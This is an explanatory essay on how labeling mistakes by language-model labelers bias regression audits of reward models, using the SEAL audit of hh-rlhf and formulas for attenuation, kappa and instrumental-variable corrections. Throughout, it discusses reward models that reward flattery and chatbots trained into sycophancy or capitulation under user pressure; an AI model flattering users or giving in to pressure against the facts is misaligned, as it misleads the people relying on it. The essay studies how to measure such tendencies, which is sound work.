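# How labeling errors bias audits of reward models, and how to correct for them

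## What does a reward-model audit with automatic labels measure?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots to write responses that score higher. A reward model that gives high scores to flattery will tend to produce a flattering chatbot, so researchers audit reward models to find out what earns a high score. They usually regress the scores on features of the responses, and a separate language model, the labeler, usually decides which responses have which features. The labeler makes mistakes. Statisticians, economists and communication researchers have long studied how such mistakes affect a regression and how to correct for them, but few published audits of reward models have applied the corrections.

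### How a reward model gets its scores

Training starts from preference pairs. For each pair, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard name for this kind of training) gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering, while the other vaguely mentions "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first without giving either response a numerical score.

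The numbers come from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns comparisons into scores. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divide top and bottom by p(A), we get

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the responses annotators chose, by minimizing −log P over those responses. The model is usually a language model with a linear "head" on top. The language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, and the head takes a weighted sum of them.

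The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, training doesn't determine whether a score of 3 on a cooking question is better than a score of 1 on a legal one. An audit should therefore compare scores for responses to the same prompt.

The single score has to reflect everything annotators care about. *Lecture 8* of the same course lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities a reward model compresses into it. The score also reflects unintended preferences, such as one for longer responses. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which annotators for public preference datasets picked the longer of two responses in 56–63% of pairs. Reward models trained on such data turn this slight preference into a strong link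 between length and reward. The score doesn't show how much each quality contributed to it, so auditors try to work that out.

### What a coefficient means

Suppose a reward model gives exactly one point per hundred words, regardless of flattery. If flattering responses average 250 words and the others average 200, the flattering responses will score half a point higher on average. An auditor who compares the two average scores will wrongly report that the model rewards flattery.

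A regression on both features avoids this. It finds the coefficients that together come closest to reproducing the scores, and the flattery coefficient is then the expected difference in score between a flattering and an unflattering response *of the same length*. In the example, it is zero. This statistical comparison is what "holding other features constant" means. It involves no editing of responses and covers only the features that the auditor put into the regression. If the auditor leaves out a feature, the regression attributes its effect to whichever included features tend to accompany it.

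Response length and flattery are correlated in real data, but the strength and direction of the correlation are hard to predict. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a rank correlation of 0.18 between response length and sycophancy score over 1,200 responses. Within individual prompt categories, the correlation reached 0.55, but it was negative in one category because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive. The study could not determine whether the judges mistook length for sycophancy or whether long responses really contain more flattery, "since praise takes words".

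The auditor chooses how much to hold constant, and that choice changes what the audit measures. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates each feature's effect on preference, controlling only for response length. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI data-science agents by human preference, reports one regression per feature and then a joint regression that estimates a coefficient for each of nine features (words, figures, tables and so on) with the other eight held constant.

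### SEAL, an audit in full

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) reports a large audit of this kind, with the labeling prompt, the code and every coefficient made public. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025.

The responses come from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations built around helpfulness and harmlessness, in which annotators chose between two versions of each conversation. It has 160,800 pairs, so there were 321,600 entries to label. The labeler was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, run at temperature 0, the setting that makes its output least random. For each entry, it returned one JSON object with values for all 19 features. Most features are true-or-false, such as whether the last response is helpful, harmless, honest, coherent, eloquent, creative, manipulative, or a refusal. Revel and colleagues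 chose yes-or-no questions after they found that the model was inconsistent at ranking values on a scale from 1 to 3. The definitions are brief, and some are nearly circular. For example, a response counts as harmless if it is "harmless to the human".

The audit covered two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets for question answering, summarization and instruction following, and the later model was trained on those plus hh-rlhf. Any difference in the coefficients between the two should show the effect of preference training on hh-rlhf.

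The regression, with W for the label that the labeler gave, is

r = αᵢ + β₁W₁ + β₂W₂ + … + ε

where r is the reward of one response in pair i, each W is 1 if the labeler found the feature and 0 if it did not, and each β is a coefficient (a "feature imprint", in the paper's vocabulary). The term αᵢ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for every pair. The last term, ε, is whatever part of the reward the features leave over. With two responses per pair, one can subtract the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response:

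r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β₁[W₁(chosen) − W₁(rejected)] + β₂[W₂(chosen) − W₂(rejected)] + … + remainder

The constant cancels, along with everything else the prompt contributes, including the arbitrary level of Bradley–Terry scores, which varies from prompt to prompt. But a pair gives no direct information about a feature's coefficient if both responses have the same label for that feature. In 73% of the hh-rlhf pairs, the labeler gave both responses the same helpfulness label and the same harmlessness label, so those two coefficients are estimated from label differences in the remaining pairs, about 43,000.

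Revel and colleagues also dropped any feature that the remaining ones predicted too well (more than 80% of its variance), since almost nothing of such a feature is left to vary once the others are constant. Their table has 15 coefficients, of which these are nine:

| Feature, as labeled | Share of chosen / rejected responses | Coefficient before hh-rlhf | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94.2% / 89.5% | −0.85 | 2.09 |
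| Helpful | 78.2% / 70.3% | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 32.4% / 26.6% | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Refusal | 4.8% / 4.8% | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.6% / 1.2% | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.3% / 0.7% | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Coherent | 87.3% / 79.8% | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | 96.3% / 93.5% | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Human's vocabulary normal or high | 98.5% / 98.5% | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The main result, in the top row, is that after training on hh-rlhf, a response labeled harmless scores 2.09 points more than one labeled harmful with the same other labels. Rewards range from −8.5 to 6.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the harmless response would win 89% of such comparisons, up from 30% before training. The premium on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 with the same training. Revel and colleagues conclude that training made the model more sensitive to the values it was meant to learn.

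Other rows are harder to take at face value. The trained model appears to penalize coherent responses by 0.38 points and honest ones by 0.17. These penalties may be real, or the labels may be wrong. It's also possible that, once helpfulness and eloquence are held constant, "coherent" captures something odd that deserves a penalty.

The estimate in the last row is even stranger. It is 0.21, about nine times its standard error, although the row describes the *human's* side of the conversation, which is mostly the same in both entries of a pair. Where the human's words are identical, the true value cannot differ within the pair, and the fixed effect should absorb it. The coefficient can therefore come only from pairs in which the labeler's two verdicts differ, and in those pairs either the human turns differ or at least one verdict is wrong. One plausible explanation is that the quality of the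 response influenced the labeler's verdict on the human, because the labeler filled in one form for the whole conversation.

Standard errors do not reflect this problem. The standard error for harmlessness is only 0.014 because the dataset is large, but it measures only the variation from sampling responses and is calculated as if every label were correct. More data from the same labeler would shrink it further without reducing the proportion of wrong labels. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not a ground truth, and some of the labels looked unstable in a small check with other labelers.

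Both reward models are from an older generation and build on DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 435 million parameters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) takes its open reward models from the September 2025 ranking of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Those models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and build on Gemma and Llama models, so the 2.09 is weak evidence about any reward model in use now. The five newer reward models that *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits to reduce their biases still compute the score as a weighted sum on top of a language model, and regression on labeled features works the same way on them as on DeBERTa.

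Some developers now use such coefficients as the reward itself. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models score responses on 89 rubric items derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They then fitted a linear model to predict the same language models' rankings of those responses, and used it as the reward in training. The fitted coefficient on sycophancy was positive with Google's Gemma, near zero with Alibaba's Qwen and negative with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They acknowledge that measurement error in the rubric scores can affect the estimated rewards. A mislabeled feature in their setup can therefore change which responses the next model learns from, in addition to misleading a reader as it would in an audit.

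### Features to compute and features to judge

A script can measure some features, such as word count, without error, so mislabeling doesn't bias their coefficients, though other problems may. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) estimates the slope of reward on the logarithm of length after subtracting the average for each prompt at each stage of training. This subtraction serves the same purpose as SEAL's fixed effects. On synthetic data with a planted slope of 0.5, the method returned 0.51.

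Flattery is different because a person or a model has to judge whether a sentence flatters. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) treats sycophancy as a composite that is easy to confuse with politeness or positive sentiment. It has a language model rate seven such attributes in one call per response, much as SEAL did. Audits often use both kinds of feature. Liu and colleagues measure length by counting words, but rely on Claude Sonnet 5 to judge how sycophantic their trained chatbots are.

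Replacing judged features with computed ones removes the need for a labeler, but the computed features may not track the qualities they stand in for. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) regressed human ratings of 29,347 responses on 12 computed features, with a fixed effect for each conversation. Seven of the features were stand-ins for qualities that the raters had also judged directly, and only two of the seven had a clear association with the quality in question. Caution phrases had almost no association with perceived safety (−0.01 in standardized units), and neither did the density of numbers and names with perceived factuality (0.01). Length had a stronger association with perceived factuality (0.09). An auditor can count caution phrases without error, but if they then call the coefficient "safety", the error is in the name instead of the label. Most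 of what people want to know about a reward model still requires judgment.

### Where the error sits

The outcome in a reward-model audit has no measurement noise, because the score that the model returns is the quantity under study. In most regressions on text the outcome is noisy. For example, the people whose ratings Chen and colleagues analyzed might well give a different number tomorrow. Anyone with the reward model can also score every response with very little computation. Revel and colleagues ran their reward models on a local machine with two graphics cards, while the labels took some 321,600 requests to a commercial service. Because the scores are free of noise, the leftover term ε in their equation is real reward that the listed features fail to describe.

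All the measurement error is then in the features, where it biases the coefficient. Random noise in the outcome would only widen the confidence interval, leaving the coefficient centered on the truth. One advantage of this setting is that an auditor who pays for careful human coding of a few hundred responses already has the exact reward for each of them.

To describe the error we need two symbols. X is the reference label, the value treated as correct for a feature, usually from careful human coding. W is the automatic label, the labeler's output for the same feature of the same response. Take 1,000 invented responses, of which 100 flatter the user:

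| | W = 1 (labeled flattering) | W = 0 (labeled not flattering) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 (flattering) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| X = 0 (not flattering) | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The table's rows give the labeler's sensitivity, the share of truly flattering responses that it labels flattering (80 of 100, or 0.80), and its specificity, the share of unflattering responses that it labels unflattering (810 of 900, or 0.90). The columns give the chance that a given label is right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV) for the label "flattering" (80 of 170, or 0.47) and the negative predictive value (NPV) for the label "unflattering" (810 of 830, or 0.98). The labeler is right on 89% of responses, but more than half of the responses it labels flattering are not.

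Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while PPV and NPV change with how common the feature is. If 500 of the thousand responses were flattering, the same rates would give 400 correct positives and 50 false ones, so the PPV would be 0.89, while the NPV would fall to 0.82. The danger is greatest when the feature is rare. SEAL's labeler marked about 0.9% of responses as breaking someone's privacy. If it wrongly marked as few as one in 200 of the responses that broke nobody's privacy, most of its marks would be false, and the coefficient of −1.10 would mainly describe those wrongly marked responses.

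Errors can be just as lopsided in the other direction, with far more missed cases than false flags. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter answers in users' written feedback and had an independent coder check them. Of the comments the rules flagged, 77% were such requests (PPV 0.77), but the rules found only 22% of all the requests (sensitivity 0.22).

A regression that uses W as if it were X yields a naive estimate, and every coefficient in the SEAL table is one. The harmlessness coefficient, 2.09, is the gap in reward between responses that gpt-4-turbo labeled harmless and those it labeled harmful, with the other labels held equal. It is also the gap between responses that are actually harmless and harmful only if the off-diagonal cells of the table for harmlessness are close to empty, and the SEAL audit had no human-coded sample to fill in those cells.

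## How accurate are the labels, and what would make one correct?

Revel and colleagues checked gpt-4-turbo's labels against those of two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, instead of human labels. The two models relabeled a random 1% of hh-rlhf, or about 1,600 pairs. Their labels largely agreed with gpt-4-turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, somewhat less on helpfulness, and far less on sentiment and eloquence, where some labels were uncorrelated.

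The audit's finding that the premium on eloquence fell depends on these labels. If two labelers' eloquence labels are unrelated, at most one of them is measuring eloquence. The two small models may be the ones at fault, since they are much weaker than gpt-4-turbo, but comparing models with each other can't settle that. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because models can make the same mistake, and some agreement is due to chance. gpt-4-turbo labeled about 92% of responses harmless, and a second labeler that assigned that label at random at the same rate would agree with it 85% of the time.

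### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually allow for lucky matches with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would match if each kept its own share of positive labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The invented flattery labeler from earlier matches the reference label on 89% of responses, and chance agreement is 76.4%, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. If half of the responses were flattering instead of a tenth, the same labeler would match on 85%, but kappa would rise to 0.70.

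Kappa can therefore be higher in a validation sample with extra positive cases than in the full dataset. *The As-If Machine* (2026) enriched its validation sample of 200 responses with likely positives because its labeler found the feature of interest in only 10% of responses. The labeler's kappa was 0.91 with one human rater and 0.80 with the other on the whole sample, but 0.71 and 0.66 on the 100 responses drawn at random. Those 100 contained only 9 to 13 positive cases, depending on the rater, so the 95% confidence interval around the 0.71 is wide, from 0.39 to 0.93.

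Overall accuracy hides errors on rare features even more thoroughly. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), a labeler sorted 384 answers into seven categories and matched the human label on 86.5% of them, but it found only two of the 13 answers that humans had labeled correct but uncertain. For hedging, which had 56 cases, its sensitivity was 0.84 and its PPV was 0.75. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has an extreme case, in which two annotators found no hedging in 77 refusals and two candidate labelers agreed with them every time. We can't estimate the labelers' sensitivity from this agreement, because the annotators found no hedging for them to miss.

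### Which features labelers get right

Refusals are easy to recognize. The annotators in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* agreed on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all in each of 100 responses. In *The Company You Keep* (2026), the labeler found all 13 refusals among 52 responses and did not label any other response a refusal.

Features close to sycophancy are much harder to label accurately. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examines whether a model holds its position or gives in when a user attacks it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies what happens to a model's claim after the user disagrees, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) pools many kinds of undesirable behavior. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate human-written social media comments for more familiar qualities such as insult.

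| Feature | Labeler with human | Humans with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.90 | 0.78 | Sachdeva and Boudol |
| Insult | 0.87 | 0.72 | Sachdeva and Boudol |
| Dehumanizing language | 0.73 | 0.55 | Sachdeva and Boudol |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.66 | Sachdeva and Boudol |
| Undesirable behavior, pooled | 0.71 | 0.76 | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Fate of a disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* |
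| Capitulation under pressure | 0.41–0.47 | 0.40 | *Beyond Social Pressure* |

The first four rows don't show that models outperform people, because Sachdeva and Boudol compared each model with the median of more than 200 human ratings per comment, which is much steadier than one person's rating. Their human column also uses a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, instead of kappa. Still, the 0.90 suggests that current models can label sentiment, at least when the texts vary in sentiment as widely as these comments, which vary more than chatbot responses do.

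Models and people can also agree closely overall while consistently reading a question differently. For one comment telling an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of the human raters saw dehumanization, compared with 22% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the more severe items too literally.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar but much larger check than SEAL's, in which 21 models compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes. When two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on which was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These figures probably overstate agreement, because they include only comparisons in which each model gave the same definite answer with the responses in either order. As in SEAL, harm is among the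 features on which models agree most.

Models agree with clinical experts less about safety than about guidance. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four labelers with experts who had psychiatric training, using the average scores each gave to nine chatbots. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters rank the same items, was 0.85–0.95 for guidance but only 0.26–0.69 for safety. Part of the gap may be due to how similar the chatbots were in safety. The experts' average safety scores all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, and a small labeling error matters more when the true differences are small. The same problem could affect harmlessness in hh-rlhf, where nearly every response gets the same label.

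The labelers also rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. Uniform inflation wouldn't change the slope in a regression on the ratings, but it would create false positives for an auditor who converted them into yes-or-no labels. Asking yes-or-no questions directly can also produce false positives. SMU's *Are AI Models Smart Enough Yet to Measure Ad Performance?* (2026) describes a "yes bias" in off-the-shelf models, which answered yes to most questions about advertisements whether or not that was correct. SEAL's labeler can't have had a strong yes bias on every question, since it marked under 1% of responses as breaking privacy. A milder bias would be hard to notice on a feature such as honesty, where the labeler answered yes about 95% of the time.

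The most favorable evidence comes from *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), which tested GPT on more than 1,000 human-annotated tasks and found it accurate across domains. This is a good reason to try a language model as a labeler, but it doesn't show that the model labels any particular feature accurately, including the sycophancy-like features in the table, which are among those auditors care about most.

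### Three standards for a correct label

In the last two rows of the table, the labeler agrees with a human about as well as humans agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases near the boundary between holding and capitulating, rather than to systematic labeler error, though the human comparison used only 30 items. If that's right, the correct label for those cases isn't obvious. An auditor has to choose a standard for correctness, and that choice determines what the coefficient can mean.

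The simplest standard is the judgment of a trained human coder who follows a written codebook. Wherever the automatic label W differs from the coder's label X, the labeler is wrong, and a validation sample shows how often that happens. An auditor who corrects for these errors can say how many more points the reward model gives to responses *that coders using this codebook would call flattering*. Other coders or another codebook could yield a different number, and both numbers could be correct.

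But most readers want to know whether the reward model rewards flattery. For that question, the true label is the property itself, which we can call T, and human coders, like automatic labelers, measure it imperfectly. The auditor therefore needs to know how noisy both the human and the automatic labels are. Hardy's *All that Glitters*, a study of classroom teaching ratings, found that standard metrics computed against unreliable labels can hide how good or bad both the labels and the models are. For some features, there may be no single T to recover. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) argues that disagreement over psychological concepts can come from ambiguity in the concept rather than from mistakes. In that case, more careful coding won't help until the auditor defines the feature more narrowly.

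An auditor can also take the labeler's own judgment as the standard. W is then correct by definition, and the naive estimate needs no correction for label error. But SEAL's 2.09 is then only a premium on what gpt-4-turbo labels harmless when given this prompt. This narrower result would be useful to a developer who planned to filter training data with the same model and prompt.

In SEAL's appendix, Revel and colleagues lean toward this third standard, describing the labels as an approximation of how a policy model (the chatbot in training) may "perceive" the text. That claims more than the definition supports, because gpt-4-turbo is not the chatbot in training, and their own check gives little reason to think all models perceive eloquence alike. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) cites a review of fourteen published studies in which agreement between different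 models' labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha).

The main text of SEAL goes further and describes 2.09 as the difference in reward between harmless and harmful text, which is a claim about T. To support it, Revel and colleagues say they believe their labels are at least as reliable as human ones, and cite a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with crowd workers. That comparison covered other texts and other labels, so it did not measure the accuracy of gpt-4-turbo's harmlessness labels on hh-rlhf.

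Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, reject the third standard for research use. They hold that the researcher's concept and rubric determine which labels are correct, and that the model applies them as a trained coder would. In their tests on business texts, changes in the prompt or the model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. If the labeler's verdict were correct by definition, each of those changes would also have changed the correct answer.

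### When the human labels are noisy too

Auditors who want to make claims about T need to account for errors in the human labels, but they usually treat those labels as correct and adjust the automatic ones to match. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025), a study of television advertising, explains why this falls short. Random errors in the human labels shrink the coefficient on those labels, multiplying it by the labels' reliability, which is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. A correction that aims at this coefficient leaves the shrinkage in place.

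Suppose one extra point on a flattery scale truly raises the reward by 1.00, and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6. A regression on the human ratings would give 0.60 on average. If the naive estimate from automatic labels is 0.50, a successful correction will raise it only to 0.60. Having humans rate 20,000 responses instead of 200 would give a much narrower confidence interval, still centered on 0.60. If the automatic labeler is less noisy than the human raters, so that the naive estimate is 0.75, the correction will lower it to 0.60, further from the truth.

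The second situation seems to occur in practice. The study collected 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 television ads. Uncorrected coefficients from automatic labels were sometimes closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than coefficients from human labels were, particularly for features on which human raters disagreed most. The benchmark is itself an estimate, and such cases were difficult to identify with standard validation metrics. Skipping the correction is not safe either. An earlier version of the paper, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025), found that off-the-shelf labels could produce statistically significant effects in the opposite direction from those based on human labels. Both results concern ads, but the same shrinkage arithmetic applies to a reward model.

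The proposed remedy is an instrumental variable, here a second measurement whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Let two coders rate the same responses, and write their ratings as A = T + u and B = T + v, where u and v are their errors. Let the reward be βT plus other things unrelated to T, u or v. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they vary together, and

cov(r, B) = β · var(T)  and  cov(A, B) = var(T), so cov(r, B) / cov(A, B) = β

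The errors drop out because they are unrelated to each other and to everything else in the equations. In the example, if the variance of A is 1, var(T) is 0.6. The ordinary regression on A then gives 0.6 / 1 = 0.60, while the ratio gives 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.00. The second coder must rate responses whose outcomes are known, which is not a problem in an audit.

Independence is harder to secure. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) sets out similar conditions for two human coders. Their mistakes must be independent, and the text may influence their labels only through the true label. If both coders tend to mistake length for flattery, their errors are correlated and cov(A, B) is too large. If the reward also rises with length, cov(r, B) is wrong as well. The estimate is also unstable when the coders are unreliable, which is when correction is most needed, because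 the method then divides by a small, uncertain cov(A, B).

Yes-or-no labels bring a further difficulty because their errors depend on the true label. A flattering response can only be mislabeled as 0, and an unflattering one can only be mislabeled as 1. Suppose two independent coders each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, 10% of responses are flattering, and the true coefficient is 1.00. A regression on one coder's labels gives 0.45, while the ratio gives 1 / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 1.43. The true coefficient lies between these estimates, so they can serve as bounds. To get a single number, the auditor would also need estimates of the coders' sensitivity and specificity.

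A second language model might be able to replace the second coder. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method for combining several imperfect labels without gold-standard human labels. Its simulations, based on political advertisements, draw the labels independently given the true category and the ad's other characteristics. Real labels are unlikely to be that independent. The three most accurate sets of labels in the paper's data all came from GPT-4 with different prompts, and the same model will probably repeat some of its mistakes across prompts.

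### An exact measurement with an uncertain name

Some studies avoid labeling the regressor at all. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, started from text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. They took the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each preference pair and trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that re-expresses each difference using a few active features from a fixed set, on average four out of 32. They then used logistic regression to predict which response the annotator chose from the activation of each feature, controlling for the difference in length. (The outcome is a human choice here and not a reward score, but one could regress reward differences on the same activations.)

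The activation is calculated, so the regressor contains no labeling error, but the activation still needs a description. To get one, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs with large activations and asked what distinguished the responses. For data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, one description was "refuses user's request", and the feature lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. That figure is the effect of the activation. If the activation is also high for curt or evasive answers, the figure reflects those answers as well as refusals, and the error is in the description.

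Movva and colleagues test each description's "fidelity" by giving it to a second model, GPT-5-mini, along with 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. GPT-5-mini scores each pair +1 if the first response fits the description better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. They keep the description if the correlation between these scores and the feature's activations is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

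A correlation can be significant, meaning it would be unlikely if the true correlation were zero, and still be weak. With 32 features, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05 / 32, or about 0.0016, and with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 passes. A description with that correlation would account for only about 3% of the variation in the activation (0.18 squared). With 3,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.06 would pass. The size of the correlation is more informative than whether it passes, although even a perfect description would score below 1, because GPT-5-mini can give only three answers and the activation varies continuously.

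Many of the descriptions that passed may be much better than this minimum. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing, and an LLM judge matched 60% of the explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and judged all of them interpretable. Movva and colleagues still call their descriptions incomplete and recommend reading examples across the range of activations before relying on a description. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* applied a similar significance test to the same kind of feature, and 18 of 32 descriptions passed. Its test pairs had large activations, where a description is most likely to fit, but the regression also uses weaker activations.

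## Why does random label error shrink a coefficient?

An audit regression compares the rewards of responses that have different labels. If some labels are wrong, each group contains responses that belong in the other, so the groups differ less in the feature than they would with correct labels. They therefore also differ less in reward, which makes the naive estimate too small.

A short calculation gives how much the coefficient shrinks if the error is *nondifferential*, meaning that once we know whether a response truly has the feature, its label doesn't help predict its reward. This condition fails if the labeler mistakes long responses for flattering ones, the reward model favors length, and the regression omits length. The formulas come from statistics, economics and epidemiology, and they apply here because an audit regression is an ordinary linear regression. However, the examples of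 label error in those fields involve job postings and radon, not reward models.

### Scores with random noise

Suppose a labeler rates flattery from 0 to 10, and the reward is r = α + βX + ε, where X is the reference score. The automatic score is W = X + U. The error U averages zero and is unrelated to X and to ε, which makes it *classical* error. With one feature, the regression slope is the covariance of r and W divided by the variance of W:

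cov(r, W) = cov(βX + ε, X + U) = β · var(X)

var(W) = var(X) + var(U)

naive slope = β · var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The last line is exact only in the limit of a very large sample. The fraction is called the attenuation factor, and for classical error it equals the reliability of the scores. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, the factor is 0.8, so a true slope of 0.50 appears as 0.40.

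Suppose the average score is 5 and both the true scores and the errors follow bell curves. A response labeled 9 probably has a high true score and a positive error, and the true scores of such responses average only 8.2. For responses labeled 1, the average is 1.8. The labels are 8 points apart, but the average true scores are only 6.4 points apart, so the average rewards differ by 3.2. Dividing by the label gap gives a coefficient of 3.2 / 8 = 0.40, a fifth less than the 3.2 / 6.4 = 0.50 given by the true scores.

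Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, simulate this effect with a true slope of 0.50. The estimated slope is 0.49 with perfect scores and 0.29 after they add random noise. Raising every score by one point leaves the slope at 0.49 and changes only the intercept.

Classical error also requires that one more point of true flattery raises the label by one point on average. If a labeler compresses its scores toward the middle of the scale, this requirement fails and the coefficient can be too large. For example, if each true point raises the label by only half a point and the noise is small, the coefficient roughly doubles, because the same change in reward is divided by half as large a change in the label.

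### Errors that leave the slope alone

With *Berkson* error, the true value scatters around the recorded value, rather than the reverse. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives an example from radon research, in which researchers assigned the area average to people who had no measurement of their own. If the area averages are exact and exposure varies equally within every area, then X = W + V, where X is the true exposure, W is the assigned average, and V is an error unrelated to W.

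*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of the attenuation factor, cov(X, W) / var(W), that also covers Berkson error. Under Berkson error, cov(X, W) equals var(W), so the factor is 1 and the slope is right on average. But the part of the truth that W misses goes into the residual, which widens the confidence interval. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* notes that both kinds of error reduce a study's power to detect an effect.

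A labeler's errors may or may not shrink a coefficient. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, Hyslop and Imbens (2001) analyze recorded values that are optimal predictions of the truth from the available information. The errors in such predictions are unrelated to the predictions, so using the predictions as a regressor causes no bias. A labeler meets this standard only if the responses it rates 7 have true scores that average 7, those it rates 2 have true scores that average 2, and so on.

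A validation sample can distinguish classical from Berkson error, but average accuracy can't, because both kinds of labeler can make errors of the same typical size. The slope from regressing the reference scores on the automatic scores in that sample estimates cov(X, W) / var(W). A slope near 1 suggests little attenuation, and a slope of 0.6 suggests that the naive estimate is missing about 40% of the effect.

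### Yes-or-no labels

Most of SEAL's labels are true or false. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) points out that the error in such a label can't be classical, because its direction depends on the true value. The formula with var(U) therefore doesn't apply, but the general form still does, and we can derive it for true-or-false labels by comparing two averages.

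With a single yes-or-no feature, the naive estimate is the average reward of the responses labeled 1 minus the average reward of those labeled 0. Let having the feature add β to the reward. A fraction PPV of the first group truly has the feature, so the group's average includes β · PPV. In the second group, a fraction 1 − NPV has the feature despite its label, and that average includes β · (1 − NPV). Everything else is the same in both groups on average, because the error is nondifferential. The difference is

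naive estimate = β · (PPV + NPV − 1)

Suppose flattery truly adds 2 points to the reward, 10% of responses flatter, and the labeler has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. (The labeler in the earlier table had a specificity of 0.90.) Among 1,000 responses, the labeler marks 80 of the 100 flattering ones and mistakenly marks 45 of the other 900. The PPV is 80 / 125 = 0.640. Of the 875 unmarked responses, 855 don't flatter, so the NPV is 855 / 875 = 0.977. The attenuation factor is PPV + NPV − 1 = 0.617, so the auditor reports that flattery adds 1.23 points.

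The same labeler does far worse on a rarer feature:

| Share of responses that flatter | Correct labels | PPV | NPV | Attenuation factor | Naive estimate (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.941 | 0.826 | 0.767 | 1.53 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.640 | 0.977 | 0.617 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.139 | 0.998 | 0.137 | 0.27 |

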